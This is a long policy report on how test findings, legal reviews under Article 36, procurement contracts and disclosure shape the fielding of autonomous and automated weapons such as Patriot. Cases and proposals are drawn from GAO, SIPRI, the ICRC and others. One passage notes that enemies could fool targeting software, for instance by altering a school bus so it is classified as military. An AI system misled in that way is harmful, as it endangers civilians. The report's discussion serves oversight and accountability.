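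The order cut DOT&E from the 94 people in place to 46, a reduction of just over half. GAO starts from the 126 authorised civilian posts, many of them apparently vacant, and finds that the order removed 76 per cent of them. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025.

GAO audited the effects in the first half of 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the number of programmes DOT&E oversees had stayed between 237 and 266 for four years, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. The services must still test an autonomous weapon that is not on the list, but DOT&E may not check their plans or conclusions.

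DOT&E also covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster route for developing and buying weapons, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use the faster route to avoid legally required tests.

The remaining staff told GAO that they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This gap is serious for automated air defence because jamming and interference between radars can produce false tracks that an ordinary test would not reveal. GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times reports that GAO did not identify a weapon where this had happened. An undocumented fault would be hard for auditors to find so soon after the cuts.

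Hegseth openly accepted some of this risk in November 2025, when he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops who wait years for a weapon are also in danger, and they may learn some of its limits faster by using it than testers would on a range. But a fault discovered this way may harm the crew or the pilots of friendly aircraft.

By August 2026 DOT&E had also taken all its public reports off its website, including some that had been available for years. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that public reports help ensure the military corrects dangerous faults. The watchdog group POGO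 has put copies of annual reports and oversight lists online.

Anyone with a Defense Department access card can still open the collection, so the restriction mainly affects outside researchers, journalists and voters. It may also affect foreign militaries that use American weapons, unless they receive the findings through official channels. NDTV reports that the Pentagon has also not released its revised targeting doctrine, although the document is unclassified and earlier editions appeared online.

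A Senate defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to conduct operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command could pass test findings to its crews quickly because it would employ both the testers and the users. But it would also be judging weapons it wanted to field, a conflict of interest that an independent test office exists to avoid.

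### From a test report to a training course

Patriot's misclassified tracks show how much has to happen before a test finding reaches a crew. Under the Army procedure that Hawley described in 2007, the response to a finding depended on what needed to change:

| | Fault in hardware or software | Fault in training, tactics or procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Who would correct it | The programme manager | The Army's training command, or the command in charge of the units |
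| Required response | A "get well" plan, as a condition of releasing the system | None, not even a formal acknowledgement |
| Who follows it up | The Army's independent evaluator | Nobody with the authority to insist |

Because of the misclassified tracks, engineers needed to improve the software, and crews needed to know about the fault until they did. The "get well" plans did not guarantee a repair, since a shortage of money or other constraints could delay it, but nobody had to produce even a plan for warning the crews. The evaluator could tell the training command about a problem but could not make it respond.

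If the training command had decided to act on the finding, its staff would have had to turn it into a lesson, an instruction in the manual, and a simulator exercise in which an approaching aircraft looked like an anti-radiation missile. The units would then have had to add a check to their procedures. Without that check, a crew might have learned about the fault on the course but had no agreed way to deal with it.

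Secrecy can stop a finding before it reaches crews. A soldier with the right clearance could read the classified volume on Patriot's capabilities, but would first have to know that it contained something relevant. Crews may not need the most sensitive details, such as the exact speeds and angles that confuse the software, which would be useful to an enemy. A warning that a descending friendly aircraft can look like a missile, along with a way to check, reveals much less.

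A tight schedule can put a weapon into service before its limits are fully documented. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials will issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, so that operators can use a system before its longer-term documentation is complete. The first crews may therefore have only a brief notice about the conditions in which it fails.

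The memo also requires officials to use test results from other parts of the government, and bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a significant change creates a new risk. This avoids waste when conditions are the same, but a counter-drone weapon that worked well at a remote desert base might perform differently near a busy airport with many radio signals, and a new review would depend on someone recognising that difference as significant. Under the memo, though, delivering a weapon is not a success until operators have the training and permission to use it safely. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

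Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need. The directive's separate requirements for testing and training still apply, but senior officials no longer have to verify, before fielding, that crews and commanders have and use adequate training material on the weapon's limits.

A summary can also omit the conditions under which a finding holds. A staff officer might report "no false engagements in 3,000 passes" without mentioning that the transponders were working and no other radar was nearby. On a briefing slide, this might then become "no false engagements in testing". Both statements would be true, but a commander who saw only the slide would not know to worry when a second battery switched on its radar nearby. The summary should keep the conditions even if it has to leave out the number of passes.

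### Certifying systems or their users

Two proposals from 2026 would make it harder to field a weapon without passing on what testers know. The advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require that military AI systems be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each developer would have to show that its system met standards for robustness, human oversight and other qualities. The developer would also supply a standard document, called a model card, listing the assessments it had carried out, representative training data, suitable uses and known ways the system fails.

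In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. A model card stating where the training images came from would let a commander in Germany see the problem before relying on the system. ARI argues that certification has to come early because most of the conditions for effective oversight are already set once a system enters service.

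The early timing is also a weakness. Before a contract, a developer may have tested the system only with its own engineers, so the card could omit mistakes that arise when tired soldiers use it. The card would go out of date when the developer retrained the model. The Pentagon would need to update it after each significant change and after operational tests, and somebody would still have to turn it into instructions for crews.

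ARI also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react quickly would be exempt, probably including Patriot when it is defending against missiles. Even where the rule applied, five seconds would help only an operator who knew what to check and had the information on the screen.

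*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that Pentagon policy covers the development of lethal autonomous weapons in detail but gives commanders too little guidance on when and how to use them. It proposes that soldiers who plan for or use these weapons complete special training and receive a formal qualification, and that one organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, take overall responsibility. Testers would then have an obvious place to send findings about training, which they lacked in the Patriot programme.

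Deveraux also suggests that staff complete a checklist before each use, so that they consider restrictions suited to the mission. If the checklist included the conditions from the weapon's tests, such as working transponders and no neighbouring radar, a planner would have to notice when the mission did not match them. Another proposal is a database of mishaps, modelled on the one for aviation safety, to pass lessons to developers, trainers and users. In 2003, a similar system for near misses might have linked the false tracks in Jordan with those in Kuwait.

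A certificate does not prove that a soldier understands the weapon. Patriot crews were already certified in 2003, based largely on routine drills. A useful qualification would have to test whether soldiers could recognise situations in which the system was unreliable, and expire when an update changed those situations. Deveraux also treats rapid defence against incoming missiles as cooperation between people and machines rather than the use of autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether the new qualification would apply to Patriot crews.

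## What legal reviews of weapons examine

In the Netherlands, a commission reviews the legality of each new weapon. Once the defence minister approves its opinion, any conditions go into the weapon's operating instructions or into a directive from the Chief of Defence to the whole armed forces. Up to 2017, very few weapons had passed without conditions, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017), a comparison of nine countries from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The US Army's training command, by contrast, did not have to acknowledge the test finding that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles. A legal review gives such findings another way to reach the crew, if they affect whether the weapon's use is lawful.

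### The duty in Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, means or method. The word "some" matters most to crews because few weapons are unlawful everywhere, but many are unlawful in certain places or against certain targets. A reviewer who finds such a case should restrict the weapon's use.

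The four stages cover almost everything from the first idea to entry into service. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) argues that a review can be light while a state is only studying a weapon but should become more thorough during development. States that buy weapons have the same duty as those that build them. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stresses that a buyer cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review. The buyer therefore needs performance data, much of which the seller holds.

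More than 170 states belong to the protocol. The United States does not, but its defence department has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. The United States treats these reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. Israel is also outside the protocol and reviews its weapons. Lawand considers that the duty arguably extends to every state, because no state may use unlawful weapons and each needs some way to check whether its weapons are lawful. Buchan argues more narrowly that the general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law requires every state to review a weapon before fielding it, but not at the earlier stages, and only for compliance with humanitarian law.

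Few states seem to comply. Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN disarmament office, estimated that around 20 conduct reviews (UNODA, 2024). That is less than an eighth of the number of parties, although some governments may review weapons without saying so.

States also disagree about which parts of an automated weapon need a review. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it identifies and engages rockets in one unbroken process. By that reasoning, a review of Patriot would include the software that classifies tracks. The US Army's definition, as Boulanin and Verbruggen quote it, covers only components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect". Read literally, this includes the missile but could leave out the software that misclassifies an aircraft as a target. Buchan would also review software that only advises people, such as Israel's Lavender, which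 marks suspected militants for human analysts to check, but American policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems.

### From description to decision

Article 36 prescribes no method, but the published procedures have much in common. Reviewers begin with a technical description of the weapon, its intended targets, and how it causes damage. They consider its normal or expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon. For an air defence system, that should include the firing modes and where they will be used, because automatic mode raises far more legal questions beside an international airport than over an empty desert.

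Next, reviewers check whether the weapon is specifically banned, as chemical weapons and blinding lasers are. The result can differ by state. New Zealand belongs to the treaty that bans cluster munitions, while the United States still treated them as legitimate weapons in its 2017 policy. An ordinary anti-aircraft missile would pass this step.

If no specific ban applies, reviewers check the weapon against the general rules. These prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and indiscriminate weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

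None of the general rules that Lawand lists protects a state's own aircraft from its own missiles. The Patriot shootings of 2003 therefore fall largely outside the purpose of a legal review, and a reviewer could approve a weapon that sometimes hits friendly jets. The risk of destroying an airliner like Flight 655 clearly falls within that purpose. The same fault can cause both kinds of accident, because software that mistakes a descending fighter for a missile might also mistake a descending airliner for one. A reviewer looking for dangers to civilians could therefore also find a danger to friendly pilots.

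Reviewers cannot apply the general rules without test evidence. Lawand's list includes the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rates, and the area the weapon affects. Article 36 does not specify an acceptable error rate. If a system has made no mistakes in 300 passes by civilian aircraft, its true error rate could still be 1 in 100, and the reviewer has to judge whether that is low enough.

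The reviewer can then approve the weapon, refuse it, approve it with conditions, or ask for a design change. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous weapon that sets fire to its targets. Using it against people would break the rule on unnecessary suffering, so the reviewer should allow it only against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

### How a condition becomes an order

A department of Belgium's military academy fired non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and built computer models of the impact. Using these studies, the Belgian review commission recommended guidelines for users, notably on safe distances, which soldiers can follow without knowing anything about the tests.

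Conditions on automated weapons are usually harder to apply. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of these conditions, but someone would still have to decide how much rain counts as bad weather.

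Suppose a reviewer approves an air defence system's automatic mode "only where no civilian aircraft fly". A staff officer would have to turn this into a rule of engagement, such as keeping batteries in semi-automatic mode until the air traffic authority confirms that it has closed the airspace. Planners would have to send each battery the closure times. Trainers would teach crews to check those times before changing mode, and to leave automatic mode if an unexpected aircraft appears. A simulator exercise could include an airliner that strays into the closed area.

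The condition can fail at any of these points. In the United States, the lawyer who reviews a weapon generally cannot act alone to attach conditions. The lawyer can recommend training or rules of engagement, but other officials write them through separate procedures, typically for non-legal reasons. In Belgium and Norway, the review's findings are advisory, though Belgian officials usually follow them and Norwegian officials give them significant weight.

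Even when a rule is binding, the crew may not be told the reason for it. A commander who does not know that the software confused airliners with missiles in tests might think the rule too cautious and relax it during an attack. The condition may also hold when the staff write the plan but no longer hold when the battery fires. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, so a plan based on the airline timetable could have shown the airspace as clear while the airliner was still in it.

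Legal advisers in the field could help. Article 82 of the same protocol requires states to make them available to commanders. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting at which several participants wanted users and their advisers to know the conditions for which reviewers had assessed a weapon. An adviser who knew these conditions could warn a commander that a planned mission fell outside them.

### Nine national procedures

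Boulanin and Verbruggen sent governments a questionnaire about their procedures. The answers describe the position in December 2017.

| State | Who reviews | Part played by engineers and users | Effect of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Six-member ministry commission, including a research adviser and a doctor | Experts from the weapon's programme take part | Advisory, usually followed |
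| Germany | Steering group from across the defence ministry | Technical and operational experts join as needed | Binding unless overruled |
| Netherlands | Commission chaired by the Chief of Defence, with a working group | The armed services and equipment agency sit on the working group | Minister's decision binds the armed forces |
| New Zealand | Director of defence legal services | Weapons specialists and suppliers advise | Binding, no appeal |
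| Norway | Committee led by the ministry's international law section | Joint headquarters, logistics and research bodies are members | Advisory, with significant weight |
| Sweden | Independent delegation appointed by the government | Arms technology and military experts are members | Advisory, open to appeal |
| Switzerland | Law of armed conflict section of the ministry | Lawyers may consult experts from various fields | Purchase requires a positive finding |
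| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre | Project teams, scientists, forces' experts and manufacturers are consulted | Formal written legal advice |
| United States | Authorised lawyers, with separate rules in each service | Engineers, software developers and safety officers may contribute | Purchase must meet legal requirements |

Engineers have some part in most of these procedures. In the British one, the experts whom the lawyers consult must confirm the facts in the written advice before anyone signs it, which should catch any misreading of a test report. The role of users is less certain. The Dutch services send representatives and American lawyers coordinate with the end user, but none of the nine countries describes a permanent seat for people who will operate the weapon. A senior officer on a committee may not know, for example, that an IFF panel's range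 gate stays where the operator left it.

The countries also disagree on whether reliability is a legal matter. Germany's steering group receives a statement of the weapon's reliability and remaining risks. The Dutch commission can take reliability data into account but usually does not, because the procurement process already considers reliability. Leaving reliability to procurement makes sense for a rifle, since a jam mainly endangers the soldier holding it. But if an automated weapon misidentifies one aircraft in 100, the victims of its unreliability may be civilians.

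The public has little access to the results of legal reviews. Sweden and New Zealand allow the public to request some documents, while Belgium and the Netherlands restrict access to officials who need the information. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that American records are classified, but Lawand had reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and open to freedom of information requests. Either the practice changed or the two accounts refer to different records.

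Governments' answers to a questionnaire are good evidence of how a review is supposed to run, but not of how often reviews change a weapon, because the compendium of answers does not count refusals, redesigns or conditions. It includes only a few details, such as that unconditional approval is rare in the Netherlands and that Sweden conducts two or three reviews a year. Even a count of refusals could miss bad purchases that a review stopped, because Dutch officials warn the requesting service early if a decision is going to be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon.

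### Why automation makes reviews harder

Traditionally, a reviewer asks whether a weapon can be used lawfully and leaves its users to judge each attack. A soldier with a rifle, for example, has to tell combatants from civilians. An autonomous weapon system does some of this work in software, so the reviewer has to find out how well the software does it. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that the traditional method is not enough and that reviewers need to be more involved in studying and developing the weapon.

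Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, proposes an additional "functional review" in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Reviewers would list the software's targeting tasks and the legal rules that govern each one. They would decide what standard of performance satisfies those rules, then have the system tested in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They might find that it can perform a task lawfully in one situation but not in another, a limit its crew would need to know. In March 2024, Australia planned to trial this step over the next 12 to 24 months.

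Lawyers depend on engineers for nearly all of this evidence. Buchan thinks reviewers need not be technical experts but must understand how developers trained a system and what the test results mean. With modern AI, even the engineers may not fully understand the system. If nobody can explain why it distinguishes combatants from civilians so well in tests, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Besides the familiar danger of unrepresentative training data, Buchan notes that enemies could deceive the software, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

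Buchan says it is up to the engineers to satisfy reviewers on these points. If they cannot, reviewers may have to limit the system to defensive use or to stable, predictable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or refuse approval.

If a reviewer approves a weapon on the condition that a person controls it, they need evidence that this control would work. A rule that a person must approve each shot would not have helped the Patriot crews who confirmed a wrong identification in 2003. The reviewer would need to know how many of the software's mistakes operators catch, how much training operators will receive and how long they will have to decide.

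Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja note in Articles of War's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that manufacturers may hold extensive performance data, which contracts and trade secrecy can keep from the state. Nakamitsu has suggested requiring manufacturers to conduct legal reviews themselves. This could expose problems while the design is still easy to change, but a manufacturer has a financial interest in approval. The Dutch commission never accepts a private manufacturer's assurance of legality as sufficient.

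### When to review a weapon again

A legal review covers one version of a weapon. Most proposals for repeating reviews call for a new one when the weapon changes or when people learn something new about it.

Buchan would require a new review of a modified weapon if the change is material. Software that defends a military's own networks would need one if the military modified it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. He would also require a new review when a state's legal obligations change, such as when it joins a treaty. Swiss rules similarly require a review if a modification alters a weapon's performance or intended use.

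Lawand adds another reason for a new review: new evidence about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the state has bought it. This would cover faults that were there from the start. Such a rule could have applied when the Israeli data on Patriot's drifting range gate arrived in February 1991, whereas a rule about modifications might not have, because nobody had just altered the software. Belgium already has a rule about new evidence, and the Dutch commission can set a date for another review when it approves a weapon. It revised one of its opinions extensively in 2015.

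Either rule works only if someone tells the lawyers about problems with the weapon. Reports of Patriot's false tracks in 2003 did not reach all the units that needed them, and a legal office in a distant capital would have been even less likely to receive them.

Australia has gone further and plans to review autonomous weapon systems throughout their lives. Copeland describes three stages, in which lawyers first inform the designers of the state's obligations, then determine whether the weapon is lawful before its use in war, and finally monitor whether it remains lawful in service. Buchan rejects the idea that Article 36 requires continuous review, but a state can choose to do more than the treaty requires.

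Continuous review has a practical advantage for systems that learn in service, because they can change a little every day without anyone issuing an update, and there may be no obvious moment at which the change becomes material. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve, to address this problem. One option is to approve the system up to a certain error rate and require a new review as soon as monitoring shows a higher one. This would be slow to detect an increase in rare errors, since the weapon might have to hit several wrong targets before the increase became clear.

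Legal reviews can be too slow even for weapons that do not learn. A commission that reviews two or three weapons a year could not keep up with Ukraine's hundreds of new weapon types and constant drone modifications. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss how reviews can remain effective when developers update systems continually, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's PILAC programme.

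Several countries have a faster procedure for urgent needs. In Belgium, legal advisers can assess a weapon if the commission cannot meet in time. The United States speeds up the purchase but still requires the legal review. A state could also review a group of similar updates in advance. It might approve any change of radio frequency, for instance, but require a new review for any change to target recognition. Engineers would then need to know which kind of change they were making, but small software changes can have unexpected effects.

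Detailed recent guidance is still scarce. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third in a series convened by Australia, where government experts presented their national practices. Goussac and Liivoja were preparing a list of good practices with four colleagues that year. They advise states to fit reviews into faster, repeated development cycles rather than conduct a single review before purchase.

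### Whether national reviews are enough

When governments drafted the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The idea won little support, and Article 36 left the task to each state. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, points out that these reviews have no international oversight or established standards. Two states could review the same air defence system and attach different conditions to its use, or one could attach none, and the civilians it puts at risk would have no way of knowing.

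Critics of relying on existing law want common rules. Boulanin lists eight governments that clearly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2015, including Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. In *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), the campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, urged governments to begin negotiations. In 2026 it argued that the use of military AI had so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, and it called for a credible framework of rules. The ICRC, which publishes the guide to national reviews, also wants a new treaty. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, it urged states to launch negotiations at a conference in November 2026.

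Defenders of reviews reply that the law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and that a careful review can stop one without waiting for a treaty. Israel has called reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons. Governments disagree about new rules, but in 2023 a UN expert group agreed that reviewers should consider a weapon's technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and targets, according to another article in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series*.

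People can support both weapon reviews and a treaty. Goussac and Liivoja accept that national reviews cannot replace international rules, but they expect states to use reviews to carry out whatever rules they adopt. The poor record of Article 36, which Jevglevskaja also criticises in *International Law and Weapons Review*, weakens the claim that reviews already provide enough protection. It also suggests that many governments might sign a new treaty and then do little to implement it.

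A common rule would have one advantage over a secret review, because outsiders could compare what happened with the rule. If a treaty barred automatic fire near civilian air routes, investigators could check flight records and radar data for a violation after an airliner was lost. Each state would still need people who understood the weapon well enough to turn the rule into settings, training and orders.

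## How procurement and disclosure can make militaries more transparent

Lawyers who review a weapon and instructors who teach crews to use it can work only with information that their military can obtain. When a military buys a weapon from a company, much of the information it can obtain depends on the contract. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that governments should use purchasing to turn their general promises about military AI into specific duties for suppliers. Their SIPRI study, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, is based on official documents, interviews and a closed workshop.

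Foreign pilots who fly near the weapon also need to know its limits. They have no contract with the manufacturer, so they depend on what governments tell each other.

### What a contract can secure

Goussac and Boulanin divide a purchase into six phases, from assessing what the military needs to reviewing the result. Two of them largely determine what the buyer will later know. Officials first write the requirements, which should be explicit and testable before suppliers bid. The contract then specifies what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for failures.

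Testers cannot check a requirement that a system be "reliable" unless it specifies how to measure reliability. A tender for an air defence system could set a maximum rate of false engagements, describe the air traffic and radio interference in which the supplier must demonstrate that rate, and list the records the supplier must hand over. Bidders would then know how the system would be tested while they could still change its design. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish such expectations, including acceptable error rates and test protocols, partly because many AI suppliers are start-ups that are new to defence.

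The buyer also needs access to the test data, because a supplier's summary may leave out failed runs or the conditions of successful ones. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want each military to have its own means of testing a supplier's claims, either in-house or through outside evaluators it trusts. In November 2025 Britain began piloting one such tool, the AI Model Arena, which compares models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Goussac and Boulanin report no results from it. The right to test is also of little use without people who can carry out the tests, and SIPRI notes elsewhere that militaries are short of staff who understand AI.

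Contracts need a separate clause on updates, because some suppliers offer "AI as a service" and keep changing the software after delivery, usually through a cloud platform. The clause could require the supplier to announce each change, name the tests it has repeated and explain what crews must relearn. It could also let the military postpone installation. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts also provide for repeated legal assessments as a system changes, and require suppliers to share the documents that lawyers need.

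Training is harder to write into a contract. A supplier could fulfil a promise to train 40 operators with a week of routine drills. A stronger clause would make the last payment depend on whether those operators could recognise situations in which the software fails, using scenarios new to them. The supplier would then have to disclose those situations at least to the people who write the scenarios.

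These contract terms are mostly proposals. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when a system cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how officials apply such guidance when they have to buy quickly.

### Buying faster

Governments have good reasons to speed up procurement. The US Air Force's F-35 programme began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011. By contrast, the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Britain now allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. By default, it fields a basic version early and improves it in service. The American Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed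 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a type of agreement that avoids the usual federal purchasing rules.

Ukraine has gone furthest in letting combat units buy directly. Through Brave1, a state programme, they can order from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. These units are unlikely to have their own weapons lawyers or test ranges. Products reportedly go through a central legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details of how it works. The soldiers who order a product may never see the reviewers' findings unless they appear beside it in the catalogue.

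Faster purchasing can also help militaries learn more about the systems they buy. Officials who talk to suppliers throughout a project can ask why a system needs AI, and they can demand test data for each new version. But this close contact can also let companies shape the military's requirements to suit their products. Goussac and Boulanin used Ukraine, the United States and Britain as examples, but could not determine how well any of them meets its commitments under the faster procedures. They do not compare weapons bought with and without strong disclosure terms, so their case for such terms relies more on reasoning than on evidence of results.

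### Importing an air defence system

When a state orders a system like Patriot from abroad, its lawyers have to review the weapon and its instructors have to write a training course. The exporter's armed forces hold the records of operational tests and accidents, and the manufacturer holds the software, the engineering test results and the list of known faults. The importer knows its own aircraft and airspace, but nobody has yet tested the system there.

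The importer wants to be confident that the system will wrongly engage fewer than one in 1,000 friendly aircraft that pass it. That takes about 3,000 passes without an error, by the rule of three. The importer can afford 300, which by themselves could show only that the rate is below one in 100. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the exporter.

The exporter reports 3,000 passes without an error. If the importer learns only this total, it may accept the weapon and use its own 300 passes to repeat similar flights. If it also learns that every aircraft had a modern transponder and that no other radar was operating nearby, it might instead send its older aircraft past two neighbouring batteries, as they would fly in a war. Three errors in those 300 passes would suggest a rate of about one in 100 in these conditions, ten times the limit. The lawyers could then restrict automatic mode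 where the batteries stand close together, and the instructors could build an exercise around the errors.

The exporter may have classified the test conditions, and the manufacturer may regard the rules for identifying tracks as a trade secret. The contract could let a few cleared officials read the test records in the exporter's offices. It could also let the importer run recordings of its own air traffic through the software at the factory without seeing the code. That would show which aircraft the software misidentified, though not why. Some allies have agreements that ease defence trade, such as a 2007 treaty that exempts specified defence goods from normal export licensing between Australia and the United States. Such a treaty would help the importer's reviewers only if it also covered the technical data.

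A year later the manufacturer sends an update that corrects a fault another customer found. The importer needs to know whether its crews have been exposed to the same fault and whether the update affects the results of its 300 passes. It may want the right to keep the old version until it has retrained its crews, but that right is of little use if the manufacturer stops supporting that version. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that states can become dependent when they import military AI, and proposes five governance questions to ask before signing a contract.

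A country that imports a weapon may be the first to find a fault in it, as Israel was with the Patriot's clock error in 1991. Contracts could require every customer to report such faults to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer to warn all other customers within a fixed number of days. They should also specify what a warning must contain, such as how long the system can safely run without a restart.

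### Four kinds of disclosure

A purchase contract binds only the buyer and the seller. Governments that want to inform other militaries can disclose at least four kinds of information:

| What a state discloses | What another military learns | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| How it conducts legal reviews | Who reviews weapons, at what stage, and whether the finding is binding | Whether the rules and offices exist, but not what they decided about a weapon |
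| How it tests weapons | Which conditions testers try and what they count as a failure | Whether the method finds known faults in its own weapons |
| Test results, shared with allies | When the weapon endangers friendly aircraft | Some of the results, by flying its own aircraft past the weapon in an exercise |
| Accident reports | What failed, and perhaps why | The account, against its own radar records, wreckage and witnesses |

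Some governments already disclose how they review weapons. Nine described their procedures for SIPRI's 2017 compendium, and officials have compared procedures at the meetings that Australia convenes. This disclosure takes little effort and reveals no weaknesses in a weapon, but it does not help a pilot approaching a foreign air-defence battery.

Militaries could share test methods by using common scenarios. During the expert talks in Geneva in August and September 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute held four workshops where delegates worked through realistic uses of autonomous weapons, according to UNODA. The workshops dealt with legal questions, but engineers could use shared scenarios similarly. Each military might simulate an airliner that departs late, or a damaged fighter returning without a transponder, and compare methods with others without revealing its weapon's score.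 Testers would have to keep some scenarios secret, or suppliers would prepare their systems for the published ones.

Allies have the most immediate use for test results. Three American jets were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, reportedly to a Kuwaiti fighter, so American pilots have an interest in how allied crews identify aircraft. The most useful results are ones they can act on. For example, if tests show that a battery often misclassifies aircraft that descend towards it without a working transponder, planners can give pilots whose transponders have failed another route home.

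Governments publish some accident reports, including the British summary on the Tornado and the American report on the cruiser Gettysburg. Both governments had lost an aircraft and could hardly hide the loss. Near misses are easier to hide, and a government must collect reports of them from its own crews before it can warn its allies.

### System cards for weapons

AI companies publish system cards for some commercial products, describing how the complete system works, how the developer tested it and where it fails. The advocacy group ARI proposes a similar model card for military AI, but it centres on the AI model. A weapon needs a system card because dangerous mistakes often arise from interactions between components that each work as designed, as with the IFF panel and main computer on the cruiser Vincennes.

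A card for an air defence battery could give the software version, the intended operating environment, and the number of test passes under each set of conditions. It could describe known failures by what the crew would see on the screen, such as a missile track that appears where no launch has been detected. It could also list the changes since the last version and the training they require.

A government could issue the card in several versions. Crews and legal reviewers would receive the full version. Allies might receive one without the details most useful to an enemy, and the public might receive one that covers only the types of test and the review procedure. If every ally used the same headings, planners could also learn from blank entries. A planner who found nothing under "other radars nearby" would know that either nobody had tested the system under that condition or nobody was willing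 to share the result, and could keep friendly aircraft away in both cases.

Such cards for weapons remain a proposal. A supplier writing a card would have a reason to play down its system's failures, so the card's value would depend on independent testers who could correct it.

### What governments have agreed

In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, training that covers the system's limits, and steps such as legal reviews. States that endorse it also commit to releasing appropriate information about how they carry it out, but each government decides what is appropriate. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

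The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, focused on how to turn principles into practice, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed its non-binding principles, which include testing and training. The United States and China did not endorse them.

At the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Arguello recommended closer scrutiny of purchases, systems that outsiders can audit, and communication about incidents. These were one speaker's proposals and do not bind governments.

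The longest-running talks concern lethal autonomous weapon systems. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group, the GGE on LAWS, drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained these provisions:

- **Legal review:** States should review these weapons, and the draft encouraged the "voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States", subject to national security and commercial secrecy.
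- **Testing:** States should conduct tests, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", so that people understand what the weapon can and cannot do.
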